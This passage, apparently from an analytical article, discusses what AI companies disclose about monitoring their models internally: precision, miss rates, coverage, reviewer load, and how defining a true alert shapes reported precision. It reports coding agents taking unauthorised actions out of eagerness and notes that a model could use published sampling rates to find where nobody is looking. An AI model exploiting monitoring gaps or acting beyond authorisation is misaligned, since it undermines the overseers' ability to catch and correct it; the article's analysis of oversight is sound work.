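| Precision at each severity level | How much of the budget goes to false alerts |
| Share of planted cases missed, and misses estimated from random audits | How much a lack of alerts means |
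| Share of each type of traffic that the monitors read | Which activity the other figures describe |

OpenAI has already given response times for urgent alerts, and Anthropic has given sampling rates. But Diario TI found no numerical detection rates in OpenAI's October disclosure, and Anthropic's report, it found, did not give the percentage of high-risk internal use that its monitors cover. Google DeepMind has proposed measuring coverage, detection ability and response time. Those measures would fill in much of the table, but they would not show how many alerts each reviewer handles.

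A monitor's precision figure needs to come with a definition of a true alert. A DeepMind prototype reviewed about a million coding-agent tasks, and most of the events it flagged came from misunderstandings or excessive eagerness, with no hostile intent. A company that counts only hostile behaviour would record those events as false alerts, while a company that counts any unauthorised action would record many of them as true and so report far higher precision for the same monitor.

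Publishing everything could be risky, since an attacker or a model might use detailed sampling rates to work out where nobody is looking. Precision, review times and overall miss rates reveal much less. An outside reviewer could see the full data, plant its own test cases at unannounced times, including nights and weekends, and publish the results as ranges. METR's reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic are a start, although both companies could remove confidential material before publication.
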